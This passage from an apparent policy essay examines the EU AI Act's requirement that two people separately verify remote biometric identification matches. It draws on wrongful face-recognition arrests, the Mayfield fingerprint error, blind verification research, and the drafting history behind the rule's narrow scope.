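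Suppose an old system produces 100 false matches, 80 to ordinary strangers and 20 to lookalikes. A reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of the matches to strangers and 55% of those to lookalikes, for a total of 15 mistakes. A new system produces 20 false matches, two to strangers and 18 to lookalikes. At the same error rates, the reviewer makes ten mistakes. The new system is better because fewer innocent people are misidentified, but the reviewer now confirms half of all false matches instead of 15%. A second reviewer who decided independently would catch almost nine of the old system's 15 mistakes, but fewer than five of the new system's ten.

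How much this happens in practice depends on whether people and algorithms find the same faces confusing. Howard and colleagues expect that they often do, because both judge by facial features. But averaging an examiner's judgments with an algorithm's works well, which suggests that they also make different errors. Nobody seems to have measured how much their errors overlap for the algorithms that police use today.

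### Who checked the match before a wrongful arrest

By June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had identified at least 15 people whom US police had arrested since 2019 because of bad face recognition results, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). In most of these cases, at least one person looked at the match before the arrest.

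In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from a stranger and found out that it was stolen. Investigators at the sheriff's office ran a face recognition search using footage from the car park, and the software flagged Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". That figure is a similarity score, not an 85% chance that he was the seller. Richardson spent 86 days in jail, although he lived about 400 miles away in North Carolina and his time cards showed that he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville.

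Besides the investigators, the buyer and his brother also judged Richardson's face. Each looked at a photo line-up, in which the police mix the suspect's picture with pictures of people known to be innocent. Such a line-up doesn't independently confirm the software's match, for a reason the ACLU explained in a lawsuit over another Florida arrest. The software picks someone who resembles the culprit, and the police then choose the other pictures for their resemblance to that person, not to the culprit. A witness who looks for the most familiar face will tend to pick the software's candidate, and so is likely to repeat any mistake the software made.

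That lawsuit concerns Robert Dillon, who lived 300 miles away when police in Jacksonville Beach arrested him over an attempted child abduction. An investigator at the same sheriff's office had run the search for them with grainy surveillance pictures. The county's sheriff said he would throw an officer out of his office for offering a match alone as probable cause, the level of evidence US police need for an arrest. McConvey (2026) nevertheless concludes in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that the police treated candidates as probable cause when they should have treated them as leads to investigate.

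In another case, police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted a woman who had used a false military identity card to withdraw money from a bank, and a face recognition search led them to Angela Lipps in Tennessee. According to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, the officer in charge appears to have relied on the match and on comparisons with her driving licence photograph and social media accounts. More photographs of Lipps could show only whether she looked like the woman in the video, and the software had already picked her for that resemblance. She had spent months in jail by the time her bank records showed that she was buying cigarettes in Tennessee when the fraud took place.

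A second human opinion can fail in the same way even without software. After a series of bank robberies in 2014, US police arrested Steve Talley and held him for almost two months. His estranged ex-wife had mistakenly identified him in the security footage, and an FBI face examiner later agreed with her, according to UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018).

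American courts have begun to ask for evidence beyond the face match itself. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue the detective who had him arrested for cheque fraud. Osorio alleges that the detective relied only on a face match, against his own department's policy. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank. The court has not yet decided whether his account of the investigation is true.

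### Detroit's two examiners

Detroit's police adopted a two-person check in 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed one. The policy required a second examiner and a supervisor to review a candidate match before a detective could receive it as a lead. It also limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions.

The search that led to Detroit's best-known wrongful arrest took place a few months before this rule, so the case does not show whether the rule works. In March 2019, a Michigan State Police examiner ran a face recognition search on a still from a shop's security video and produced an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams as a lead. A Detroit detective then showed six photos to a security contractor who worked for the shop, and she chose Williams. She had seen the thief only in the same video, so she and the examiner had both relied on one poor recording. Officers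 arrested Williams in front of his family in January 2020.

Porcha Woodruff's arrest in February 2023 is more troubling for the policy because the second-examiner rule was already in force. After a carjacking, police ran a face recognition search on footage from a petrol station, which returned an old police photograph of her. The victim picked the same photograph from a line-up. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the victim had not described a pregnant woman. Detroit's police chief blamed the detective work and the line-up. Accounts of the case concentrate on those, so it is hard to tell whether the second examiner checked the match carefully and still got it wrong, or only signed the form.

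Williams settled his lawsuit against the city in June 2024. Detroit's police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* describes the central requirement as that police must have independent evidence beyond the match before they can get a warrant. The settlement also required the police to review their earlier cases. Detroit had already required more than one examiner, and its main reform was to require a different kind of evidence.

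The Eurasia Review article proposes that any police force ask what reliable evidence would still connect a person with the offence without the algorithm's suggestion. In the cases of Richardson, Lipps and Osorio, there seems to have been very little. A second reviewer might have rejected any of these matches, but a call to Richardson's employer would have settled his case without anyone having to judge his face.

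### Live alerts and the *Bridges* judgment

An officer who responds to a live alert has an advantage over a detective with a still image, because the officer can look at the person's face from several angles and ask for a name. In British deployments, an operator at a screen and an officer in the street may both judge an alert before anyone stops the person, and the officer sees more than the operator. The officer's judgement is a useful second check, although the stop itself may be the harm, as it was for Thompson.

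False alerts have also been a small share of all alerts in recent trials elsewhere. Police in Western Australia reported in 2026 that they had scanned more than 905,000 faces and received 209 alerts, of which eight were wrong. The force gave its error rate as 0.0009% of faces, but for officers responding to alerts, the rate was almost 4%. The force does not treat a live alert alone as grounds for arrest.

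In August 2020, the Court of Appeal for England and Wales considered human review as a safeguard in a case that Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had brought against South Wales Police over its use of live face recognition in Cardiff. The court ruled the use unlawful, partly because the force's rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also breached its legal duty to consider equality by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex.

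The force pointed out that its officers always checked a match before acting on it. The court accepted this as a safeguard but did not think it was enough to meet the equality duty. That duty concerns what a public body must find out about its own methods, and checking individual matches does not show whether the software is biased. The court also observed that people make mistakes, particularly when identifying others.

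A 2025 test by Britain's National Physical Laboratory illustrates the court's concern. It examined the software that British police forces use for more than 25,000 face searches of the Police National Database a month. At one of the lower thresholds, searches for people who were not in the test database wrongly returned a candidate 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Even a reviewer who judged every face equally well would wrongly confirm matches for Black and Asian people more often at that setting, because the software would return more false candidates for them. A second reviewer of the same ability would reduce the mistakes for every group but leave the ratio between the groups unchanged.

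## Which features of the weapons rule could be used for biometric matches

The US nuclear two-person rule and Article 14(5) both call for a second person, but they differ on almost everything else.

| | Nuclear two-person rule | Article 14(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | One person tampers with a weapon or launches it | A deployer acts on a false match |
| Required knowledge | The task and its safety rules, well enough to notice a wrong step | "Competence, training and authority", with no set standard |
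| Separation | Locks and keys that one person cannot operate alone | The word "separately", which the provider can put into software or instructions |
| Disagreement | The work stops, or the crew casts no vote to launch, though other crews still can | The deployer may not act, but might ask a third person |
| Selection | Background and medical checks, training and a commander's authorization | The deployer chooses |
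| Exceptions | Safety rules for particular weapon systems, and dangerous emergencies | EU or national law, for police, migration, border control and asylum only |
| Records | Violations and, in some procedures, each completed step | The search, the database, the image and the reviewers' identities |

The biggest difference is that a second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers sometimes disagree. If they always agree, they confirm the same false matches, and the pair is no better than either of them alone. A second launch officer prevents a lone launch even if the two officers always agree, because neither can turn both keys.

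Under the nuclear rule, people working on an exposed warhead watch each other so that they can check each step against written instructions. Reviewers of biometric matches should instead work without seeing each other's answers, because a reviewer who sees a colleague's answer has nothing to check it against and may simply agree.

### The Brandon Mayfield case

Fingerprint examiners learned about this danger from a mistake in a terrorism case. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, describes what happened. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people, and Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. An FBI examiner searched a large database and wrongly identified the print as belonging to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.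 A second examiner verified the match, and the head of their unit agreed.

The Spanish police reported in April that their comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its identification and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police named an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, as the source of the print. Mayfield went free the next day.

Both the verifier and the unit chief knew the first examiner's answer. The unit chief later admitted that this had biased him because he thought highly of the two examiners. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, a panel of outside experts concluded that the first answer had "tainted" both later examinations. Since 2001, the unit had made thousands of identifications, and its chief had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier.

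The inspector general was more cautious than the panel and did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had caused the error. The verifier declined an interview and had left no notes. A colleague recalled that he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, which doesn't suggest a careless check. Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert whom Mayfield's lawyers had selected, made the same mistake, although he had no FBI colleagues to contradict.

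Moses's mistake shows that the error could happen without pressure from colleagues. But Moses also knew the FBI's answer, so his mistake doesn't show that a blind check would have failed. He later described how his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". A stadium that sends its matches to an outside firm could have the same problem if the firm sees the club's answer.

A blind verifier might still have made the mistake, because the prints were unusually similar, with as many as ten details in similar positions on both men's fingers. The database held prints from more than 47 million people, and a search of that size finds the people whose prints are most likely to confuse an examiner, just as a face search finds lookalikes. One member of the panel had seen 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and all but one involved a candidate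 from a computer search.

### Hiding the first answer

The nuclear rule's physical separation could become a blind check on separate screens. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) describes a similar check that the FBI introduced for its riskiest fingerprint cases. A supervisor picks a verifier from another team, who is less likely to have overheard colleagues discussing the case. The verifier receives an unmarked photograph of the print, along with photographs of the known prints instead of images from the search screen, which would reveal that the computer had matched them.

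The FBI also sends blind verifiers some cases in which the first examiner found no match or could not decide. Otherwise, a verifier could infer the first examiner's answer just from receiving the file. If a club forwarded only confirmed face matches, its verifiers could infer the answer in the same way, even if the software hid it.

Examiners told the inspector general that they could not guess the first answer in these cases. They also said they felt free to disagree, and each recalled at least a few disagreements. But the FBI had also changed its training, records and culture, so blind checks may be only partly responsible.

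Direct evidence on blind checks, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's answer, is limited. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, cite the only study of verification in firearms work, where examiners judge whether a particular gun fired a bullet. The odds of disagreement were five times higher when the check was blind. For example, if informed verifiers disagreed in 2% of cases, blind ones would disagree in about 9%. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher status.

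That study used real cases in which nobody knew the true answer, so some of the extra disagreements may have been the blind examiner's mistakes. Scurich and Albright still call non-blind verification "worse than ineffective", because it can give the false impression that two people reached the same conclusion independently. That risk is real, but the study doesn't show that non-blind verification is worse than no verification.

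For fingerprints, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* used test prints with known sources. Examiners wrongly ruled out the true source in 8.8% of the relevant comparisons. A second examiner working separately would have disagreed with an estimated 81% of these errors and repeated the other 19%, compared with about 9% if the examiners' errors had been independent. This implies a correlation (r) of about 0.1, much lower than the 0.5 used in some of the earlier examples. However, these errors were missed matches, and false matches between lookalikes may be more correlated.

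The evidence for faces is weaker. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, showed 195 people short videos of a man walking down a corridor, each followed by a photograph. Before seeing the photograph, participants read that a super-recogniser had judged it a match, judged it not a match, or not seen it.

When the photograph showed a different man, participants averaged 4.53 correct answers out of six after reading "match", 4.72 when given no opinion and 5.00 after reading "not a match". The difference between "match" and no opinion could have been due to chance. When the photograph showed the same man, reading "not a match" had a clearer effect, reducing correct identifications from 4.94 to 4.53. Participants with better memories for faces were no less affected, although only one scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser.

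Hiding a colleague's confirmation may therefore prevent only a few false matches, but it is still worth doing because it takes almost no extra effort once the software supports it.

### A lock that needs two answers

The software lock described earlier, which withholds the name until two reviewers have confirmed the match, would be the equivalent of the two launch keys. The reviewers need only the pictures to compare the faces, and without the name they can't act on the match outside the system, for instance by passing it to a steward.

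The switches in a launch centre are too far apart for one officer to turn both. In a software version of this rule, one employee could enter both answers if staff shared a password. The club could require a personal card for each login and refuse two answers from the same computer, so that an employee with a grudge couldn't get someone banned on his own.

The software should also prevent reviewers from changing an answer after learning that a colleague disagrees. The inspector general worried that FBI verifiers could be "talked into" agreement and recommended giving disputed prints to new examiners. The FBI kept a procedure in which the two examiners first discuss their disagreement.

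The club should not copy the rule that any two of a squadron's five crews can launch its missiles. If each reviewer independently confirms 20% of false matches, two reviewers will both confirm 4% of them, but at least two out of five will confirm 26%. The Air Force has a reason to accept such a rule because it also fears that a genuine launch order might fail, whereas a football club loses much less when it fails to ban someone.

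### Looking at the footage first

Even if two reviewers don't know each other's answers, they can make the same mistake if the database photograph changes how they both see the footage. Something like this happened in the Mayfield case. The first examiner charted 15 details that the Madrid print seemed to share with Mayfield's, but five of them matched nothing on Daoud's finger. The inspector general concluded that the examiner had read these five into blurred parts of the print after seeing Mayfield's prints.

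Forensic scientists call the remedy linear sequential unmasking. *Biased and Biasing* explains that examiners should look at the evidence itself before they look at the suspect's material. The FBI now requires its examiners to record their analysis of a crime-scene print before they see any known prints. If they notice something new during the comparison, they must mark it on a second photograph. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of the method that orders information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is.

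A face reviewer could first see only the still from the footage. He would note whether it was clear enough to use and describe any distinctive features, such as a scar or the shape of an ear. The software would show him the database photograph only after he had recorded this. He would not need the similarity score, and the person's record of past offences could be withheld until the club decided on a penalty.

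The Mayfield case is a good reason to try this method, but one case cannot show how many errors it prevents. Curley and colleagues discuss the method for face decisions but did not test it. It may work less well for faces than for fingerprints. An examiner can mark where a fingerprint ridge ends, but people partly judge a face as a whole and find it hard to describe.

### Testing skill

A nuclear reliability certificate shows mainly that someone can be trusted near a weapon. A certificate for a reviewer of biometric matches should show that the reviewer can tell similar faces apart, because experience and short courses don't reliably predict this skill. The certificate could expire after a year, and the club could suspend it if the reviewer's performance fell.

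The test would have to be hard enough to separate good reviewers from poor ones. Scurich and Albright describe a commercial firearms test on which examiners usually got 1% of answers or fewer wrong. The president of the company that sells the tests has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. In 2023 the company sent out a set in which none of the four bullets in question came from the suspect gun. On the three difficult bullets, about 19% of the answers were false matches.

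Some examiners had assumed that at least one bullet must match. A colleague had verified one examiner's wrong answer knowing what he had decided. A face-matching test should therefore include many lookalikes and not reveal how many pairs match. It should also have a clear rule for scoring "cannot tell", or a reviewer could avoid mistakes by never deciding.

The nuclear rules also prohibit two people with only interim certificates from forming a team. A club could likewise avoid pairing two new reviewers.

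### Planted false matches

An annual test measures how well reviewers perform when they know they are being tested. Airports also test baggage screeners during normal work. Real bombs are extremely rare, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people detected a smaller share of targets when targets appeared in 2% of images than when they appeared in 50%.

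Many airports use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners find out whether they spotted the weapon, and managers can see how often each screener succeeds. EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before they resume work if their success rate falls below a minimum.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one airport detected 88% of the planted items. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, their ratings suggested that about 34% looked unrealistic in some way. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay where no terrorist would hide it. Screeners who notice such flaws may learn to spot fakes without getting better at finding real bombs. The study did not test whether the images improve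 the detection of real threats.

To test the verification of face matches, the club would plant false matches, at least if most of its real matches are correct. Reviewers of the FBI's procedures proposed a similar test after the Mayfield case. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses to the Fingerprint Misidentification*, up to 10% of blind verifications would have contained a difficult non-matching pair. The FBI dropped the idea because making convincing decoys took too much time.

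Decoys should be easier to make for faces. The club could film a steward who has agreed to take part and whose picture is not in the database, then search for his face. The most similar season-ticket holder would be a real lookalike, so nobody would have to edit the picture. The club would still need a legal basis under data protection law for using supporters' photographs this way.

Planted false matches would probably also make reviewers reject more true ones. In the baggage experiments, making targets rarer mainly made people less willing to report one, whether or not one was there. Reviewers who expect more false matches may demand a closer resemblance before they confirm a match.

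### A procedure for the stadium

Suppose the club in the earlier stadium example runs 120 searches a season after incidents such as the thrown flare, and each returns one candidate. It could check them as follows:

1. An employee picks a still from the footage and runs the search. He does not review the result, because he would recognise a planted image as one he had not picked.
2. Two trained reviewers at separate computers each see the still and make brief notes.
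3. The software then shows them the candidate's photograph without a name or score. Each answers "same", "different" or "cannot tell" and gives a reason.
4. If both answer "same", the software releases the name. Otherwise the club does not act on the match.
5. For every ten real searches, the software adds one planted false match. It tells the reviewers afterwards and never releases the name.
6. The log records both answers, the reasons and the times.

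The next table estimates the working time, using a guess of five minutes for each review. The participants in Curley's experiment averaged about three to four seconds, but they made no notes and their answers could not get anyone banned.

| Task | Calculation | Hours a season |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing real matches | 120 matches × 2 reviewers × 5 minutes | 20 |
| Reviewing planted matches | 12 matches × 2 reviewers × 5 minutes | 2 |
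| Preparing planted matches | 12 matches × 15 minutes | 3 |
| Annual skill test | 4 reviewers × 2 hours | 8 |
| Total | | 33 |

If two people instead glanced at each match for a minute, the work would take four hours. The full procedure therefore takes 29 hours more, which costs €870 a season at €30 an hour, plus the software. It also requires three people per search, whereas Recital 73 would allow two because the employee who runs the search could be one of the reviewers.

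Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces shared mistakes. Suppose 30 of the 120 candidates are false matches and each reviewer confirms 20% of those. If the correlation between the reviewers' decisions is 0.5, the pair would confirm 3.6 false matches a season. If the procedure lowered the correlation to 0.2, they would confirm 2.2, so the club would avoid one or two wrongful bans a season, at about €600 per ban avoided. If each reviewer confirms 90% of the true matches, the lower correlation would also cause the pair to miss two or three more true matches a season.

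Nobody knows whether the procedure would lower the correlation that much. The planted matches could provide an estimate, because they show how often both reviewers confirm the same false match, but twelve a season are too few. A reviewer who confirms one false match in five would have a 7% chance of rejecting all twelve. An outside firm that reviewed matches for many clubs could collect enough results.

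### Burden and delay

A provider could object that these measures conflict with Recital 73's warning against "unnecessary burden or delays" (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 14(5) does not clearly require blind answers, and it does not mention planted matches.

But the recital discourages only unnecessary burden. A second review that repeats the first one's answer takes time without protecting anyone. Hiding the first answer from the second reviewer takes no extra time and makes the required review more useful. The software lock also creates the automatic log suggested in the recital.

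The objection is stronger against written notes and planted matches. The inspector general warned that fuller records would require the FBI to hire significantly more fingerprint staff or take fewer cases. Most extra checks will also find nothing wrong. After the Mayfield error, new examiners rechecked 16 other identifications without knowing the original conclusions and confirmed them all. According to slides NIST published, a later review of cases in which a database search had identified a single print also found no false matches.

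The FBI responded by limiting blind verification to the cases with the highest risk of error. Article 14(5) requires a deployer to have two reviewers for every match, but the deployer could limit the extra steps in the same way. The club could require notes only when a match might lead to a ban or a report to the police, and leave planted matches to an outside firm.

Delay is a bigger problem when the club wants to act during a game. Keeping two reviewers on duty for 25 four-hour games would take 200 staff hours a season, mostly spent waiting, unless they already had other work in the control room. For urgent matches, the club could drop the notes and keep the separate screens. Blind reviewers can also work at the same time, since neither needs the other's answer. If each takes 30 seconds, both finish in 30 seconds, compared with a minute if the second waits for the first.

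## Why the EU requires two people only for remote biometric identification

The AI Act's list of high-risk systems also includes software that helps officials decide asylum claims and welfare benefits or helps employers choose whom to interview. A mistake by such software can do as much damage as a false match, yet Article 14(5) requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification.

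For other high-risk systems, the Act does not seem to require even one person to approve each output before it takes effect, as Griesel and Matschak (2025) point out in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*. Somebody must be able to oversee and override the system, but the Act does not specify how many qualified people a deployer needs. An asylum office could perhaps comply with one trained official monitoring hundreds of outputs.

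### What the drafting record shows

In its White Paper on AI of February 2020, written before the Act, the European Commission promised specific requirements for remote biometric identification but left their content to a public debate. The White Paper also suggested several kinds of human oversight for high-risk systems. One was that a person must review and validate an output, such as a refusal of social security benefits, before it takes effect.

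The proposal of April 2021 already included the two-person rule. A recital stated that inaccurate systems can produce biased results, particularly with regard to age, ethnicity, sex or disability, and that remote biometric identification therefore needed specific rules on logging and human oversight. It did not explain why human oversight should require two people.

The second reviewer was one of several special requirements for biometric identification. Biometric Update's *Biometrics providers unready for AI Act requirements risk market exclusion* reports that Oliver Haase, a regulatory expert, told the industry in a 2021 talk that biometric identification was the only application with its own specific rules. Some biometric systems also needed assessment by an outside body, while providers of most other systems could assess their own.

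By November 2022 the Council of the European Union had added the word "separately" and most of what is now Recital 73, which bases the rule on the "significant consequences for persons in case of incorrect matches". The emphasis had moved from biased results to the harm that any false match can do. The final Act treats these systems as high-risk because of concern about bias, but requires a second reviewer because of concern about incorrect matches.

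Some earlier drafts would have applied the rule to more systems. Point 1(a) of Annex III determines the rule's scope, and for a time the drafts of the Council of the European Union left the word "remote" out of it. The Czech Presidency's October 2022 draft restored the word. The European Parliament's June 2023 position again used the broader "biometric identification", but the final text includes "remote".

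None of these texts explains why the two-person rule applies only to remote biometric identification. The recitals give reasons for checking matches carefully, and the Council's notes on its October and November 2022 drafts do not compare matches with the outputs of other systems. Officials may have given a reason in a meeting or a working paper, but without a stated reason, any explanation of the narrow scope is an inference.

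### The harm of a false match

The severity of harm, which Recital 73 cites, does not seem to explain why the EU requires two people only for remote biometric identification. A false match helped put Jalil Richardson in jail for 86 days, but other kinds of error can also do serious harm. A person wrongly refused asylum may face torture at home, and a family wrongly accused of benefit fraud may lose its house.

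When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it had a recent example of harm involving a risk model. The Dutch tax authority had used one to select childcare benefit claims for checks, and had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

During the negotiations, governments raised concerns about how such decisions affect people. In comments to the Council of the European Union in November 2021, the outgoing Dutch government asked that the Act leave intact the duty to give reasons for binding decisions. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), Portugal wanted transparency rules to cover automated decisions on credit, social benefits and insurance because of their "considerable impact in people's lives". Denmark argued that obligations should match the level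 of possible harm. By that principle, there is a stronger case for requiring a second reviewer for asylum decisions than for a broadcaster's search for politicians in its archive.

A better version of the argument is that a false match can harm someone who has applied for nothing and only walked past a camera. He may not know that a system has picked him out until the police stop him. An asylum seeker, by contrast, expects a decision and can usually appeal. This distinguishes a false match from a refused application, but not from a secret fraud flag, which the claimant also cannot see.

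### A claim that a person can check

A match is a definite claim that two images show the same person, and a reviewer can check it by comparing them. A credit score, by contrast, is an estimate of probability. If a bank's system gives a borrower an 8% chance of default and she repays, the score was not necessarily wrong, because 92 out of 100 such borrowers should repay. Two employees can check that the system used the right income, but neither can confirm the 8% by looking at her file.

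The purposes of human oversight also differ from one use of AI to another. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) describes three: correcting a system's errors, making somebody accountable, and bringing empathy to a decision. Empathy matters when a teacher learns that a failing student is caring for younger siblings, but it does not help a reviewer judge whether a face in a video is his. Two reviewers who disagree about a face cannot both be right, whereas two teachers might reasonably disagree about what to do for the student without either being mistaken.

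This is probably the best argument for leaving out credit scoring and much of recruitment. It works less well for other systems in Annex III, such as software that detects cheating in exams. An examiner can watch the video to see whether a student used a phone. A falsely accused student might lose a degree, but the Act does not require a second examiner.

Software that checks whether travel documents are genuine is an even clearer example. The 2021 proposal classed it as high-risk. A border officer can compare the software's answer with the document itself, and a traveller he wrongly turns away suffers serious harm. The Council removed it from the high-risk list.

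Air passenger screening is a third comparison, from outside the AI Act. Police check travellers' booking records against databases of wanted people, and an officer must individually review any hit. The EU's Court of Justice has required "clear and precise rules" to guide these officers, according to Corrêa and colleagues, but EU law does not require a second officer. A mistaken name match can get a traveller questioned, just as a mistaken face match can. However, names and dates of birth are easier to compare than strangers' faces, which is some reason to treat the two kinds of match differently.

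### A clear moment before action

A two-person rule works only where the process can wait for approval. A biometric match can wait until somebody acts on it, but software that balances an electricity grid makes adjustments continuously, and waiting for two engineers to approve one might cause a blackout. The expert group that advised the Commission in 2019 thought that human intervention in every decision cycle was in many cases neither possible nor desirable.

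A letter refusing benefits can also be held until someone has reviewed it, as the White Paper's example recognised. What happens if the reviewers disagree matters more. Under Article 14(5), the deployer then takes no action on the match, which is usually safe for the person matched. A benefits office could work the same way by requiring two officials to agree before it cut a payment, so that the claimant would keep the money if they disagreed. An employer has no such neutral outcome, because if it kept every candidate two recruiters disagreed about, other candidates would lose their places on the shortlist.

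A match may also influence decisions more than other outputs do. An asylum official who receives an automated analysis of an applicant's dialect also has an interview and documents, whereas an alert alone may prompt a stop in the street. The Council's 2022 text would similarly have taken systems off the high-risk list if their output was "purely accessory" to a decision. But an output described as accessory can still determine the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

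### The cost of doubling staff elsewhere

A second review takes little work for biometrics because most searches of passers-by, as in London, produce no match to review, whereas a recruitment system produces a score for every applicant.

The staff time needed for a second review is a good reason to leave recruitment out of the two-person requirement, but a weak reason to leave out fraud detection. If an employer receives 10,000 applications and a second recruiter spends three minutes on each, the review takes 500 hours. Reviewing only the rejections would save almost no time, because the employer rejects nearly everyone. But a benefits office that screens 100,000 claims for fraud might flag only 1,000. If a second official spent half an hour on each flagged claim, the review would also take 500 hours, compared with 50,000 hours for all the claims.

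In the explanatory memorandum to its proposal, the Commission estimated that human oversight would cost the user of a high-risk system €5,000 to €8,000 a year. Even if a second person doubled that, the extra cost would be modest for an average user, though the average is a poor guide to the cost for an immigration office with thousands of cases a month.

Governments were also trying to reduce the burden of the Act. The November 2022 note to the Council of the European Union describes changes that made many requirements "less burdensome". A proposal to require a second reviewer for hiring or welfare decisions would therefore have been unlikely to succeed. This may explain why negotiators did not extend the rule to other uses, but not why the Commission initially applied it only to biometrics.

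### The dispute over banning face recognition

The requirement may also have a political explanation. A leaked draft of the 2020 White Paper suggested a temporary ban on face recognition in public places, but the published version dropped it. An early draft of the European Commission's *Regulation on a European approach for artificial intelligence* (2021) would have banned "indiscriminate surveillance" of everyone, except where a law authorised it for public security. The published proposal banned only live identification by police in public places, again with exceptions, and classed other remote biometric systems as high-risk.

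The Commission may have added the second reviewer to reassure critics who wanted a wider ban. That would explain why biometric identification got special rules and equally dangerous systems did not. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but no document shows that anyone made such a bargain.

The critics included the EU's own data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor. In a joint opinion in June 2021, two months after the Commission published the two-person rule, they called for a general ban on the automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces, whether by face, gait, voice or other signals. Their strongest objection was the fear that people would lose the anonymity they expect in public, even if the system never made a mistake. A second reviewer does not prevent this loss, because the camera still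 scans everybody.

If the rule was a concession, it addressed a different complaint. It also applies to many uses that the ban would not have covered. Griesel and Matschak call its scope "conceivably small", partly because the Act allows live identification only in narrow exceptions. But those limits apply to police use in public places, while the two-person rule also covers searches of recorded images and use by private companies.

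### Identification that is not remote

The two-person rule's exclusion of other biometric searches is the hardest part to explain by accuracy or harm. A false match from a custody photograph can lead to the same charge as one from a security camera, and a reviewer can check it in the same way, but the Act requires two reviewers only for the camera match.

Limiting the two-person requirement to remote identification is partly justified because posed photographs should cause fewer false matches, and because a suspect in custody knows that police are trying to identify him and can object. But neither reason protects other people whose photographs are already in the database. If the software wrongly matches the suspect to one of them, that person may be given the suspect's criminal record despite having had no involvement.

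It is also unclear whether Article 14(5) would require a second reviewer for a fingerprint search like the one that led the FBI to Brandon Mayfield. The Czech Presidency restored the word "remote" partly to exclude fingerprint systems, which suggests that no second reviewer would be needed. But the final definition covers identification without a person's active involvement, "typically at a distance". That could include the Mayfield search, since whoever left the print on the bag in Madrid took no part in it.

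The boundary makes more sense as a response to surveillance, since it depends on whether people take part rather than on how often the system makes mistakes, and this supports the political explanation. Most likely, the EU required a second reviewer for biometric identification because it was already the most disputed use of AI in Europe, and the rule survived because it was easy to state and follow. The practical arguments justify leaving credit scores and job applications out of the rule, but not fraud flags, accusations of cheating or custody searches.

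### Extending second review

The Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list without a new law, but those uses would not require a second reviewer, because Article 14(5) refers only to point 1(a) of the list. The Parliament and Council would have to amend the article to extend the requirement. National parliaments may have more freedom in employment, since the Act lets them adopt rules on employers' use of AI that give workers more protection.

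Some deployers might already need two people. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with a system's risks, autonomy and context. Griesel and Matschak trace this requirement to a proposal by Parliament and expect it to place high demands on human oversight. A claimant could argue that, for a system that recommends cutting off a family's income, commensurate oversight means two officials. The provider would answer that lawmakers could have required two people for other systems but did so only for remote biometric identification. This is a strong argument against a general duty, but it does not rule out requiring a second reviewer where the evidence shows that one is not enough.

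Johann Laux, who criticised the Act's approach in work on automation bias with Hannah Ruschemeier, makes a more general argument in a 2023 article on "institutionalised distrust". Democracies don't assume that officials are competent and honest, so they divide power and make officials justify their decisions. Laux proposes overseeing AI on similar principles, including collective decision-making. His reasoning applies to any system whose overseer may lack skill or have bad incentives, so it gives no reason to single out biometrics.

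More people do not guarantee more independent judgement, however. Griesel and Matschak describe a study by Andreas Fügener and colleagues in which people who received AI advice became more accurate as a group but gave more similar answers and lost some of the knowledge unique to each person. Two caseworkers who follow the same recommendation may be a poor check on each other. Fügener's team suggested giving each person different, personalised advice. That might help in a benefits office, but it would be difficult to do for a biometric match, where the advice is a single name.

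Amnesty International reported that in the Dutch scandal, the official who reviewed a high-risk claim received no information about why the model had selected it. A second official would have lacked the same information. For such systems, two-person review would have to include a duty to show both officials the reasons for the selection and the underlying evidence.

### Overseeing the overseers

An organisation can check afterwards how well its overseers perform instead of adding a person to every decision. Laux distinguishes first-degree oversight, in which a decision depends on a person's judgement of the AI's output, from second-degree oversight, which means later reviews and audits. Article 14(5) adds a second person to first-degree oversight but does not mention second-degree oversight.

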